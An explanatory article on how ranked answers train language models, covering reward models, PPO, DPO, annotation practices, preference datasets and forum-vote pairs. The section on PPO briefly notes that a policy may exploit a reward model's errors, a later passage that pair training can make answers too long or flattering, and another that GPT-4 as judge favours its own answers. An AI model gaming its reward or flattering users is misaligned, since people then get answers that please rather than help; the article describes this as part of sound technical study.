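# Ranked human answers and other preference data for training language models

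## How ranked answers become a training signal

Preference data record which of two or more answers to the same prompt is better. Developers use them to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. This happens late in training, when a model can already write fluent text but still has to learn which answers people prefer. The judgments come from paid annotators, volunteers, users of deployed products and other language models. They also come from online forums such as Reddit and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, where people post answers and readers vote them up or down. This voting has produced a large collection of ranked human writing that was not created with language models in mind.

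The best-known way to use such judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers developed it on simulated robots and Atari games around 2017 and later applied it to text summaries, and ChatGPT made it famous. It is now only one part of late-stage training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; last revised November 2026) also covers imitation of example answers and a newer method that rewards a model when a program verifies that its answer is right. Preferences matter most when a program can't check the answer, for example in judging which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder.

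### From a pretrained model to a trained policy

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages of training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

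*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of those stages that became standard. The team used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, with about 40 contractors writing and ranking answers. First, they trained GPT-3 to imitate example answers in a set of about 13,000 prompts and answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Then models wrote several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them from best to worst. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Finally, the fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the fine-tuned model towards higher scores. The model being adjusted in this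 last step is called the policy.

The reward model learns from preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt and a label marking the better one. A ranking of K answers gives K(K−1)/2 pairs. If a contractor ranks four answers A, B, C and D, the six pairs are AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, and nine answers give 36 pairs.

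Ranking nine answers to one prompt yields 36 pairs, but these provide less information than 36 pairs from different prompts, because each answer appears in eight of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, meaning it fitted the training examples too closely and did worse on new ones. They fixed this by training on all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging the loss over them, so that a prompt with many answers counts only once. This also takes less compute, since the reward model has to process each answer only once.

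### From pairs to scores

Turning "A beat B" into numbers is an old problem in statistics, and reward models mostly use a solution that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a score r and assumes that the probability of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(\text{good beats bad}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{good}} - r_{\text{bad}})}}$$

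Suppose the reward model gives the better answer 1.2 and the worse one 0.2. The difference is 1, and the formula predicts that the better answer wins with probability 0.73. Training then needs a loss, a number that is small when the prediction fits the label and large when it does not. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the label that people actually chose, which works out as

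$$\text{loss} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{bad}} - r_{\text{good}}}\right)$$

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one scores 0.2, and 1.31 if those scores are swapped. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters in small steps to reduce the average loss, which raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's.

When people disagree about which answer is better, the loss trains the model to set a gap between the two scores that matches the split. If 73 of 100 people prefer the first answer and 27 the second, the average loss is lowest when the first answer's score is higher by almost exactly 1. Disagreement on this scale is ordinary. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The project's reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of labelers whose data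 was not used in training with 69.6%.

A score has no meaning on its own, since adding 100 to the scores of both answers leaves every prediction the same. The data also don't determine how scores for one prompt relate to scores for another, because each comparison is between answers to the same prompt, never between an answer about tax law and one about cooking. Before the last stage of training, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero.

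Pairs also omit how much better the chosen answer was. Annotators often mark this on a graded scale, but developers usually keep only which answer was chosen and which was rejected. Meta included the size of the preference in the loss for its Llama 2 models but, as Lambert recounts, removed it for Llama 3 because the benefit had shrunk. The Plackett-Luce model can fit a whole ranking at once, and becomes Bradley-Terry when there are only two answers, but pairs remain the convention.

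### What PPO and DPO do with the same pair

Once there is a reward model, the obvious plan is to train the policy to score as highly as possible. This goes wrong. A reward model is a rough stand-in for human judgment, fitted to a limited range of answers, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, warn that the policy may drift away from that range and exploit the reward model's errors instead of improving. So the standard objective subtracts a penalty for drifting:

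$$\text{maximise the average of}\quad r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer written by the policy, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to that answer, and π_ref is a frozen reference model, normally the policy as it was after SFT. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The constant β sets how strongly moving away from the reference model is penalized. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference model loses 0.23 from its score. The penalty is also used to stop the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

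Ouyang and colleagues optimized this objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the penalty is subtracted from the score. PPO then makes the answer more likely if the result was better than expected and less likely if it was worse, and it limits the size of each update. The policy trains on its own answers rather than on the original pair, which was used only to train the reward model.

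Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution. The best possible policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

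Nobody can compute the rescaling factor Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every answer that could be written. But the equation can be turned round to express the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the Z(x) terms cancel. What remains is the reward model's loss with the policy's own probabilities in place of the scores:

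$$\text{loss}_{\text{DPO}} = \log\left(1 + \exp\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{bad}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{bad}} \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{good}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{good}} \mid x)}\right)\right)$$

Training begins with the policy equal to the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69 for every pair. Each update raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one. With β at 0.1, reaching the score gap of 1 from the earlier example requires the odds of the better answer against the worse to rise by a factor of about 22,000. The best policy under the PPO objective shifts the odds by the same factor for the same two scores. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so across a few hundred tokens the change to each one is slight.

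The size of an update depends on how wrongly the policy currently ranks the pair. When the policy ranks the pair correctly with a gap of 1, the weight is 0.27. If that pair is mislabeled, the weight is 0.73 instead, so a wrong label has the most effect where the policy had the order right. This applies to any source of noisy labels, including forum votes. Removing the weighting is not a simple fix, because Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without it could make the model's output degenerate.

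DPO is simpler than PPO and takes less compute, and it works from a fixed set of answers. It assumes that the reference model could plausibly have written those answers, which is a problem when they came from somewhere else, as forum answers always do. Where the model could not have written them, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned it on the preferred answers to make it more likely to produce similar ones. PPO avoids this problem because it trains the policy on text the policy itself wrote, but the reward model must then score writing unlike anything in the pairs it was trained on.

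Early comparisons of DPO and PPO disagreed. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries of Reddit posts with summaries written by people. It preferred DPO's summaries to the human ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained 13-billion-parameter models both ways on five datasets and found PPO ahead by 0.7 points on average. PPO was 2.9 points ahead in coding but 2.5 behind in truthfulness. In 2026 Lambert wrote that reinforcement learning keeps winning out despite the simpler alternatives. Ivison and colleagues also found that better preference data improved their models more than the choice of algorithm did, which matters more for choosing data.

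### Why comparisons can teach more than imitation

Training on ranked answers is more complicated than collecting the best answers and training the model to imitate them. Part of the justification is that judging is easier than writing. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert argues that people and models can pick the stronger of two answers well before they could produce it themselves. Imitation also makes every token of an example more likely, including those in its weak passages, and gives the model no example of what to avoid.

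In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic compared imitation with learning from rankings. They trained models of up to 52 billion parameters in two ways on the same material. One copy of each model learned to imitate the good item in each pair, while the other learned to score the good item above the bad one, using the loss given above. Both copies then had to pick the better item in new cases. The imitation model picked the text to which it assigned the higher probability per token. They also tried pretraining reward models on forum votes.

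Comparison training did clearly better on tasks with a scale of quality, and its lead tended to grow with model size. These tasks were judging summaries that people had ranked, choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene (the HellaSwag test), and saying which of two situations is more pleasant for the person in it. Comparison training hardly helped on tasks with a right and a wrong answer. For the main task of this kind, the team gathered about 500,000 Python functions from public code, had models write new versions, and ran tests to see which versions worked. Both kinds of training were about equally good at finding a working version among 100 candidates. They also did about equally well at predicting the last word of a passage and on four sets of yes-or-no questions about ethics.

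Askell and colleagues find the pattern fairly intuitive. When answers range from poor to excellent, a model trained by imitation must either learn from only the best examples, which leaves little data, or copy many mediocre ones. Training on comparisons can use the mediocre answers as well. This problem mostly disappears for right-or-wrong tasks, because every correct answer is good enough to copy.

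I would not lean too hard on the second half of the finding.

The code models had already been trained on a lot of Python, so imitation started with models that were already strong at the task. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that similar experiments on maths problems had given different results. The test also measured how well models judge text, which is only an indirect measure of how well they write it.

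Rafailov and colleagues did test a writing task, summarisation. They started with a model that could already summarise, and fine-tuning it on the preferred summaries alone barely improved it. DPO started from the same model but also used the rejected summaries, and it produced the 61% win rate.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even when both are worse than what it already writes. Their simplest demonstration counts bold section headings. A small Llama model used an average of 5.9 per answer. Fine-tuning it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings over two raised the average to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. With the labels reversed, the average fell to 1.1, and when both answers had three headings,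 it stayed at about 6, so the model was responding to the direction of the difference.

The effect on general quality is much smaller but in the same direction. Geng and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that averaged 63.9 over eight benchmarks and trained it on pairs of answers written by weaker models. Imitating the preferred answers lowered the average to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5. They also proved, for the far simpler case of logistic regression, that the difference between two weak teachers can point in the right direction even when each teacher alone is misleading.

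The 81 headings also show a risk of training on pairs, which indicate a direction for the policy to move in but not where to stop. If the better answers in a dataset also tend to be longer or more flattering, training can just as easily make the policy's answers far too long or too flattering.

### Who wrote the answers, and who judged them

The loss formulas are the same whether a pair's label records a contractor's ranking, a stranger's vote or another model's output. But the behaviour a policy learns depends on where the pairs came from, so it helps to ask who wrote the answers in a dataset and, separately, who judged them. Ivison and colleagues note that people or language models can do either, and that developers can also derive the ranking from votes on public comments.

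For InstructGPT, models wrote the answers and hired contractors judged them. With AI feedback, a model also judges them. Geng and colleagues used no judge in their largest experiment. They paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter model with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one and assumed the larger model's answers were better. The 8-billion-parameter model they trained on these pairs matched Tülu 3, whose developers had used GPT-4o to grade answers from much stronger models.

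The people or models that write the answers determine what kinds of text the pairs contain and how far that text is from anything the policy would produce, while the judges determine what "better" means. The judging seems to matter more. Ivison and colleagues found that the quality of the preferences mattered more than the quality of the answers, and Geng and colleagues found that as long as the chosen answer was not much worse than the model's own, the size of the gap between the answers mattered most. On a forum, people write both answers and other readers judge them, usually by voting on one answer at a time, without being asked which of the two they prefer.

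## Who writes and who judges the answers in preference datasets

Forum readers vote without instructions, training or pay. Anyone who builds a preference dataset from scratch has to decide who judges the answers, what the judges see, what they are asked, and how to handle disagreements. OpenAI, for example, screened its labelers and gave them detailed criteria, while Anthropic let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" means. Models write the answers in nearly all of these datasets. The main exception is OpenAssistant, where volunteers wrote replies for other volunteers to rank, much as on a forum.

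### Paid annotators

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an early OpenAI project, collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts to train models to summarise them. Labelers first read each summary without the post and wrote down what they took it to mean, which revealed ambiguities that the post would have cleared up. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. The instructions listed six qualities in rough order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style. Models wrote most of the summaries, but in about 28,000 comparisons one of the two was the Reddit poster's own.

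In an earlier project, labelers had approved summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. To avoid a repeat, Stiennon and colleagues paid labelers by the hour, trained them on a shared set of examples, answered their questions in a chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. On one subset of the data, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Much of the disagreement came from the task itself. Agreement between researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest pairs to 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% on cases they had discussed.

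InstructGPT's contractors filled in a longer form. The screen showed a prompt, usually one that a customer had typed into OpenAI's test interface, and a model's answer. The contractor rated the answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether it ignored the instruction or gave harmful advice. After rating every answer, the contractor ranked them all, and OpenAI encouraged ties between answers of similar quality. The reward model learned only from the rankings.

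Ouyang and colleagues chose these contractors partly for how well their rankings matched the researchers' own, with a cutoff of roughly 75% agreement. This screening does not seem to explain how often the contractors agreed with one another. A separate group, hired through the same vendors without the test, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group. The instructions probably had more influence on what the reward model learned. OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling training data, but reversed that order for the final evaluation of the models.

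In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) gave their workers far less guidance. Their dataset, HH-RLHF, comes from live conversations between crowdworkers and Anthropic's models. At each turn the worker wrote a message, saw two replies and chose one, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply. For the helpfulness data, workers picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply.

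Asking workers to choose the worse reply worked well for finding bad behaviour but caused problems in training. Conversations in the helpfulness data tend to improve as they go on, while those in the harmlessness data get worse, so the dataset rarely shows a conversation being steered back from harm. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They advised others to have workers choose the better reply in both tasks.

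They collected about 162,000 comparisons in three rounds. The first had 44,000 on helpfulness and 42,000 on harmlessness, using replies from an early model. In the second, the model usually wrote 16 candidate replies and a reward model chose which ones to show. This round added 52,000 comparisons on helpfulness and 2,000 on harmlessness. The third added 22,000, all on helpfulness, using models the team retrained roughly every week on the newest data.

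Bai and colleagues chose workers who wrote well because they expected good writers to judge answers well too. They did not check agreement between labels during collection, and later found that researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The workers did little fact-checking and often preferred replies with broken links. When the team first reviewed its workforce, about 20 people had produced around 80% of the data, so the judgments represent a small group more than the general public.

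The chip maker NVIDIA took a stricter approach in its HelpSteer datasets, which Lambert considers the best examples of open human preference data published with the method behind it. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five annotators independently judged each pair of answers. Each annotator first rated both answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then said which one was slightly better, better or much better, and gave a written reason. The team didn't allow ties because it wanted annotators to look harder for small differences. Annotators could avoid choosing only by rejecting both answers as too bad to compare.

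The team then removed much of the disagreement by keeping only the three judgments closest to one another for each pair, and dropping the pair if those three spanned more than two steps. Suppose four annotators give −3, −1, 2 and 3, where negative numbers favour the first answer. The closest three are −1, 2 and 3, which span four steps, so the team would drop the pair. This rule removed 10% of the pairs. The team also removed the 22% of remaining pairs whose average rounded to zero, leaving 7,118.

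These steps raised agreement between judges from 0.49 in the raw HelpSteer2 judgments to 0.88 in the filtered ones. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The weighting penalises large disagreements most. The higher score is mostly a result of the filtering, and it is not comparable to OpenAI's 72%, which is a simple percentage on unfiltered labels.

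In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) extended the method to 40,476 comparisons and brought in specialists. Annotators for science questions needed a relevant degree, those for code needed software engineering experience, and those for the 13 languages other than English had to be fluent. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. They could search the web to check facts but not use language models. Under the guidelines, annotators for code also had to consider whether the answer had enough comments and followed established coding styles.

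The agency that recruits the judges may also affect the labels. Scale AI's annotators, who handled the general, science and code questions, mostly called one answer "better", while Translated's annotators, who handled the other languages, more often said "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may train its annotators to give firmer verdicts, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the answers differed less. The agencies handled different prompts, so the data can't separate the two explanations.

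Discarding disagreement, as NVIDIA's method does, may not always help. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority view of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. They still usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons with the same labor. Low-confidence labels helped their reward model less than confident ones, but including them was better than leaving them out. Removing the labelers who agreed least with others did not help either.

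### Volunteers and users

For *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) recruited more than 13,500 volunteers to write both sides of conversations with an imaginary chatbot. One volunteer wrote a prompt, several others replied as the assistant, and further volunteers ranked the replies. The dataset contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages, of which models wrote only 8,576. As on a forum, volunteers earned points when others ranked their replies highly and could lose points when others marked their replies as spam, and leaderboards showed who had the most.

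Unlike forum voters, OpenAssistant's rankers saw two or more replies to the same message and put them in order. Under the project's guidelines, replies were supposed to be polite, helpful, concise, friendly and alert to safety. The project merged the rankings with a variant of Tideman's method, an election procedure that accepts the largest majorities first and ignores any later one that contradicts them. If large majorities put reply A above B and B above C, while a narrow one puts C above A, the method ignores the narrow majority and ranks them A, B, C.

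The volunteers were not representative of the public. In the project's survey, 89.1% identified as male and the median age was 26. The 270 responses came through the project's chat server, so they over-represent the most active members, but those members also did a large share of the work.

Reinforcement learning with OpenAssistant's rankings gave disappointing results. The models did not improve on their fine-tuned starting points as uniformly as InstructGPT had, although many users felt that they followed instructions more closely. Kilcher and colleagues suspect this was partly because their reward models, unlike InstructGPT's, learned from rankings of human-written replies but then scored text written by models. They had not yet tested this explanation.

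Anthropic had the reverse problem. Its reward model was trained only on model-written replies, and it gave badly wrong scores to some answers written by the researchers. In one test, the question was how American presidential elections work. One answer was an admission of ignorance, and the other was a fluent explanation that put the total number of electors at 270 instead of 538. The reward model scored the wrong explanation much higher. Bai and colleagues think this may be because human writing was unfamiliar to the model, though a reward model could also overrate a fluent falsehood written by a model. The same concern applies to forum answers, since people write all of them.

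In other projects, members of the public judge answers but don't write them. On Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, visitors compare two models' answers and choose one or declare a tie. For PRISM, a 2024 dataset, researchers recruited about 1,500 people from 75 countries so that the judgments would come from a wider range of people than a website's visitors.

Liu, Shi and Sun give an example from PRISM in which someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, mentioned that political positions can change and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. A reward model can't learn from this pair alone whether the person chose that answer because of the correct name, the caution or the extra length. It would need many other pairs in which these features don't all appear in the same answer.

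Companies can also collect judgments from people using their products. ChatGPT has at times shown users two answers side by side and asked which they prefer. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons take less effort because users rate only one answer. Users have an advantage over hired labelers because they know what they meant to ask. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their contractors had to guess a customer's intention from the prompt and might guess wrong. But a thumbs-down does not record what was wrong with the answer, and there is no second answer to compare it with. Training on such labels requires a method that works without pairs, such as Kahneman-Tversky optimization.

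### Models and programs as judges

UltraFeedback and Nectar, both released in late 2023, used GPT-4 instead of human judges to avoid the careless labels of earlier crowdsourced datasets. They also used more varied prompts, including ones that people had typed into real chatbots. Developers usually turn UltraFeedback into preference pairs by matching an answer that GPT-4 rated highly with one it rated lower.

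In the HelpSteer3 paper, Wang and colleagues accept that GPT-4 improved on low-quality human annotation but see three drawbacks. The labels can be no better than GPT-4's judgment, and GPT-4 picked the right answer 86.0% of the time on RewardBench, a test for reward models on which the best reward models scored much higher. GPT-4 also tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it. Finally, OpenAI's terms of use can restrict what companies do with the labels. The accuracy figure and the bias concern a model from 2023, so they are weak evidence of how well the much stronger models of 2026 would judge. Licensing terms can still limit the use of a newer model's labels.

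The order of the answers also affects human and AI judges. HelpSteer2's annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of cases and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues contrast this gap of about 5 points with biases of 25% to 75% in tests of GPT-4 and Claude models from 2023. Part of the human gap may not be bias, since stronger models may have written more of the second answers.

Sometimes a program can judge the answers. In mathematics, a developer can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. Lambert describes a method for instructions with a condition that code can check. For example, a developer asks a model to describe the ocean in lowercase letters, then asks again without mentioning lowercase. The first answer becomes the preferred one, and a few lines of code confirm that it meets the condition. Lambert reports that in such narrow areas, these pairs can work better than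 pairs that someone judged for general quality.

### The datasets side by side

The agreement figures in the table use different measures. Percentages show how often two judges picked the same answer, and κ is the weighted kappa that NVIDIA used.

| Dataset | Wrote the answers | Judged them | Form of label | Size | Agreement | Licence or access | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries | Models and Reddit posters | Contractors | Pair with confidence | 64,832 pairs | 72% | Public | 2020 |
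| InstructGPT | Models | About 40 contractors | Ranking of 4–9 answers, with ratings | 33,207 training prompts | 72.6% | Not public | 2022 |
| HH-RLHF | Models | Crowdworkers | Pair | About 162,000 pairs | 63%, with researchers | MIT | 2022 |
| OpenAssistant | Mostly volunteers | Volunteers | Ranking, with ratings | 69,614 assistant replies | – | Apache 2.0 | 2023 |
| UltraFeedback and Nectar | Models | GPT-4 | Ratings turned into pairs (UltraFeedback) | – | – | OpenAI's terms may limit commercial use | 2023 |
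| PRISM | Models | About 1,500 people in 75 countries | Preferred answer | – | – | – | 2024 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Models | Paid annotators | Pair with strength and reason, plus ratings | 7,118 pairs | κ 0.49 raw, 0.88 filtered | CC-BY-4.0 | 2024 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 17 models | Paid annotators, many of them specialists | Pair with strength and reason | 40,476 pairs | κ 0.89 filtered | CC-BY-4.0 | 2025 |
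| Chatbot Arena | Models | Website visitors | Pair or tie | – | – | – | Ongoing |
| Forum votes | Forum members | Forum readers | Votes on single answers, later turned into pairs | Millions of pairs | – | Depends on the site | Ongoing |

### What a label can record

In the simplest comparison, a worker picks the better of two answers. Designers can add a scale for how much better it is, and they can allow or forbid ties. Anthropic's early scale had eight points and no midpoint, so workers had to favor one answer. Bai and colleagues then dropped every comparison marked with the weakest preference and treated the rest as equally strong. The wording and the scale still determined which pairs stayed in the dataset.

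A full ranking saves labelers time, since someone who has read six answers can order them without reading them again. A rating scores one answer by itself and has a fixed meaning, so a developer can decide to keep only answers that scored 4 or more. No number of pairwise wins would justify such a cutoff. Ratings can also separate qualities that a single preference mixes together. For example, an answer can score high on correctness and low on coherence, or high on verbosity and low on helpfulness.

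Ratings can be too coarse to show which of two answers people prefer. In HelpSteer2, two answers to the same prompt often received the same helpfulness rating, but in 45.5% of those cases, annotators who compared the answers directly still preferred one of them. Converting ratings into preference pairs by subtracting one score from the other therefore loses real differences. Wang and colleagues tried this early on and found that the resulting pairs trained comparatively weak reward models.

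Annotators can explain their preferences in writing, which gives more detail than a numerical score. The annotators in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) compared two summaries of a Reddit post, described the most important shortcoming of one summary, and then wrote an ideal summary. This gives a developer a preference, a criticism and an example to imitate from one reading of the post. In other projects, people marked individual words or passages as good or bad. Lambert finds that developers rarely make much use of such detailed feedback, because it is harder to collect.

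### Ratings and pairs on the same answers

Datasets with ratings usually also differ from datasets with pairs in their prompts and answers, so comparing reward models trained on each proves little about which kind of label is better. HelpSteer2 has both kinds of label on the same answers, which let Wang and colleagues run what they describe as the first direct comparison on matched data. They trained all their reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer.

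The rating-based reward model learned to predict the helpfulness score that annotators had given an answer, on a scale from 0 to 4. Its loss was the squared error, so a prediction of 2.5 for an answer rated 3 costs 0.25. The pair-based models used the Bradley-Terry loss. Because annotators had also marked the strength of each preference, m, as 1, 2 or 3, the team tried two ways of including it:

$$\text{margin loss} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{bad}} - r_{\text{good}} + m}\right)$$

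$$\text{scaled loss} = m \log\left(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{bad}} - r_{\text{good}}}\right)$$

The margin version, which Meta had used for Llama 2, trains the reward model to separate the scores by more when the preference is stronger. The scaled version gives a strong preference more weight, as if the pair appeared in the data two or three times. If annotators marked the chosen answer "much better" and the reward model scores it 1 point higher, the ordinary loss is 0.31, the scaled loss is 0.94 and the margin loss is 2.13.

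The rating-based and pair-based models were almost equally accurate. The rating-based model picked the better answer 93.0% of the time when it learned from helpfulness alone, and 92.4% when it learned from all five qualities. The pair-based model reached 92.7% with the scaled loss, but only 91.5% with either the ordinary loss or the margin loss. Wang and colleagues conclude that the form of the label matters less than whether training uses all the information in it, including the strength of the preference in the case of pairs.

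Combining the two worked better than using either alone. The team first trained a model on the helpfulness ratings and then on the pairs with the scaled loss, which raised accuracy to 93.7%. They reached 94.1% by extrapolating, which meant moving the model's parameters about one and a half times as far as the second stage of training had moved them. A gain from using both is plausible because ratings teach the model what good answers look like in general, while pairs add distinctions too fine for a five-point scale.

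The written reasons did not help. Models trained to read both answers, write an explanation and then name the winner scored 88.1%, while models that only named the winner scored 90.0%. The reasons were free-form and covered only about 6,600 tasks, so more or better-structured explanations could still be useful.

These gaps are small, and RewardBench is an unreliable test of them. GPT-4 supplied some of its answer keys. On those parts, a rival reward model whose training data included GPT-4's judgments beat NVIDIA's best by 11 to 19 points, but the two were within about 2 points of each other where people had supplied the key. In 2025 NVIDIA's team stopped relying on RewardBench because the best models scored above 95% and formatting quirks revealed some of the answers. The near-tie between ratings and pairs is believable, but a gap of less than a point is weak evidence that one model is better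 than another.

Besides accuracy, the form of label affects how a model's scores can be used. A score from the rating-based model is meaningful on its own, since 4 stands for a perfectly helpful answer, so it is useful for filtering example answers before fine-tuning. Scores from the best pair-based model, which ran from about −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench, can only rank answers to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues recommend the rating-based model for filtering and the pair-based model for reinforcement learning, where it was slightly more accurate.

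### What developers use now

In 2025 Wang and colleagues observed that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were hiring human specialists to annotate data, even though these companies had the strongest models available to do the work. This evidence is indirect, because a job advertisement shows that a company wants human work, but the specialists could be comparing answers, writing them or checking someone else's labels.

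By 2025 developers were using automatic checks to judge some answers, training models with rule-based rewards in mathematics, logical reasoning and competitive programming. Wang and colleagues note that the same developers stressed the need for human feedback in other areas, and list DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen among the model families whose developers used RLHF.

Buying human comparisons is expensive and often wasteful. Lambert describes a typical contract of about $500,000 in which the data arrives in batches, and the buyer throws away much of the early batches while still working out what to ask for. Vendors have limited capacity and favour large, well-known customers. Companies also pay for human comparisons to test models. Arena, which sells this service, reached annualized revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within about eight months of launching it.

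Outsiders can see little of how the leading companies use any of this. Lambert calls the collection and processing of preference data the most opaque part of late-stage training, and contracts with vendors often forbid releasing the data. OpenAI published its full instructions to InstructGPT's labelers in 2022 and later deleted them, though Lambert recovered a copy. Its Model Spec, first published in 2024, describes how its models should behave, but outsiders cannot use it to check whether the labels follow that description or whether the trained model follows the labels. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Lambert's lecture gives a figure for how much of the work at these companies has moved from human pairs to checkable rewards, AI feedback or rubrics (written criteria that a model uses to grade an answer).

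## How votes on forum answers are turned into preference pairs

Forum readers vote on one answer at a time, so a developer who wants preference pairs has to infer them from the vote totals. If one answer to a question has more votes than another, readers presumably thought it was better. This method costs almost nothing, so there are millions of vote-derived pairs. But the developer has to decide how to handle ties, negative totals and answers that had longer to collect votes. The main datasets handle these differently, and the same thread can produce one pair under one rule and six under another.

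### Anthropic's rules

On Stack Exchange, the person who asked a question can mark one answer as accepted. Askell and colleagues combined this mark with the votes to give each answer a score. For an answer with v votes, where v is zero or more:

$$\text{score} = \operatorname{round}\big(\log_2(1+v)\big) + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the asker accepted the answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

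An answer with a negative vote total gets a score of −1.

Because of the logarithm, each further point takes about twice as many votes. An answer with 1 vote scores 1, one with 3 votes scores 2, one with 7 scores 3 and one with 15 scores 4. Answers with 100 and 110 votes both score 7, so they count as equally good. The team sampled two answers with different scores from each question and skipped questions without such a pair. This gave 5.8 million training pairs.

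The team used a simpler rule for Reddit. When two chains of comments under the same post differed only in the last comment, the team labeled the chain whose last comment had more upvotes as better, regardless of which comment was posted first. It used about 50 subreddits (Reddit's topic communities) that it believed had the best data, removed deleted comments and comments from bots, and ended up with 1.1 million training pairs.

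### SHP and the head start

More people see early comments, so these comments can get higher scores without being better. The Stanford researchers who built the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) therefore kept a pair only if the comment posted later had the higher score. They took that comment to be the one readers preferred, because it scored higher despite having less time to be seen.

One list on the SHP dataset card reverses the time order of the comments in each pair. Anyone who rebuilt the dataset from that list alone would collect the pairs that SHP was designed to exclude. In the card's introduction and field definitions, the winning comment is the later one, as it is in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), which uses SHP to train and test models.

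SHP also requires a Reddit score (1 plus upvotes minus downvotes) of at least 10 for the post and at least 2 for each comment. The post must be an unedited text post from before 2023. The researchers left out adult content and any comment by a moderator, a deleted user or the person who wrote the post. They took at most 50 comments from each post.

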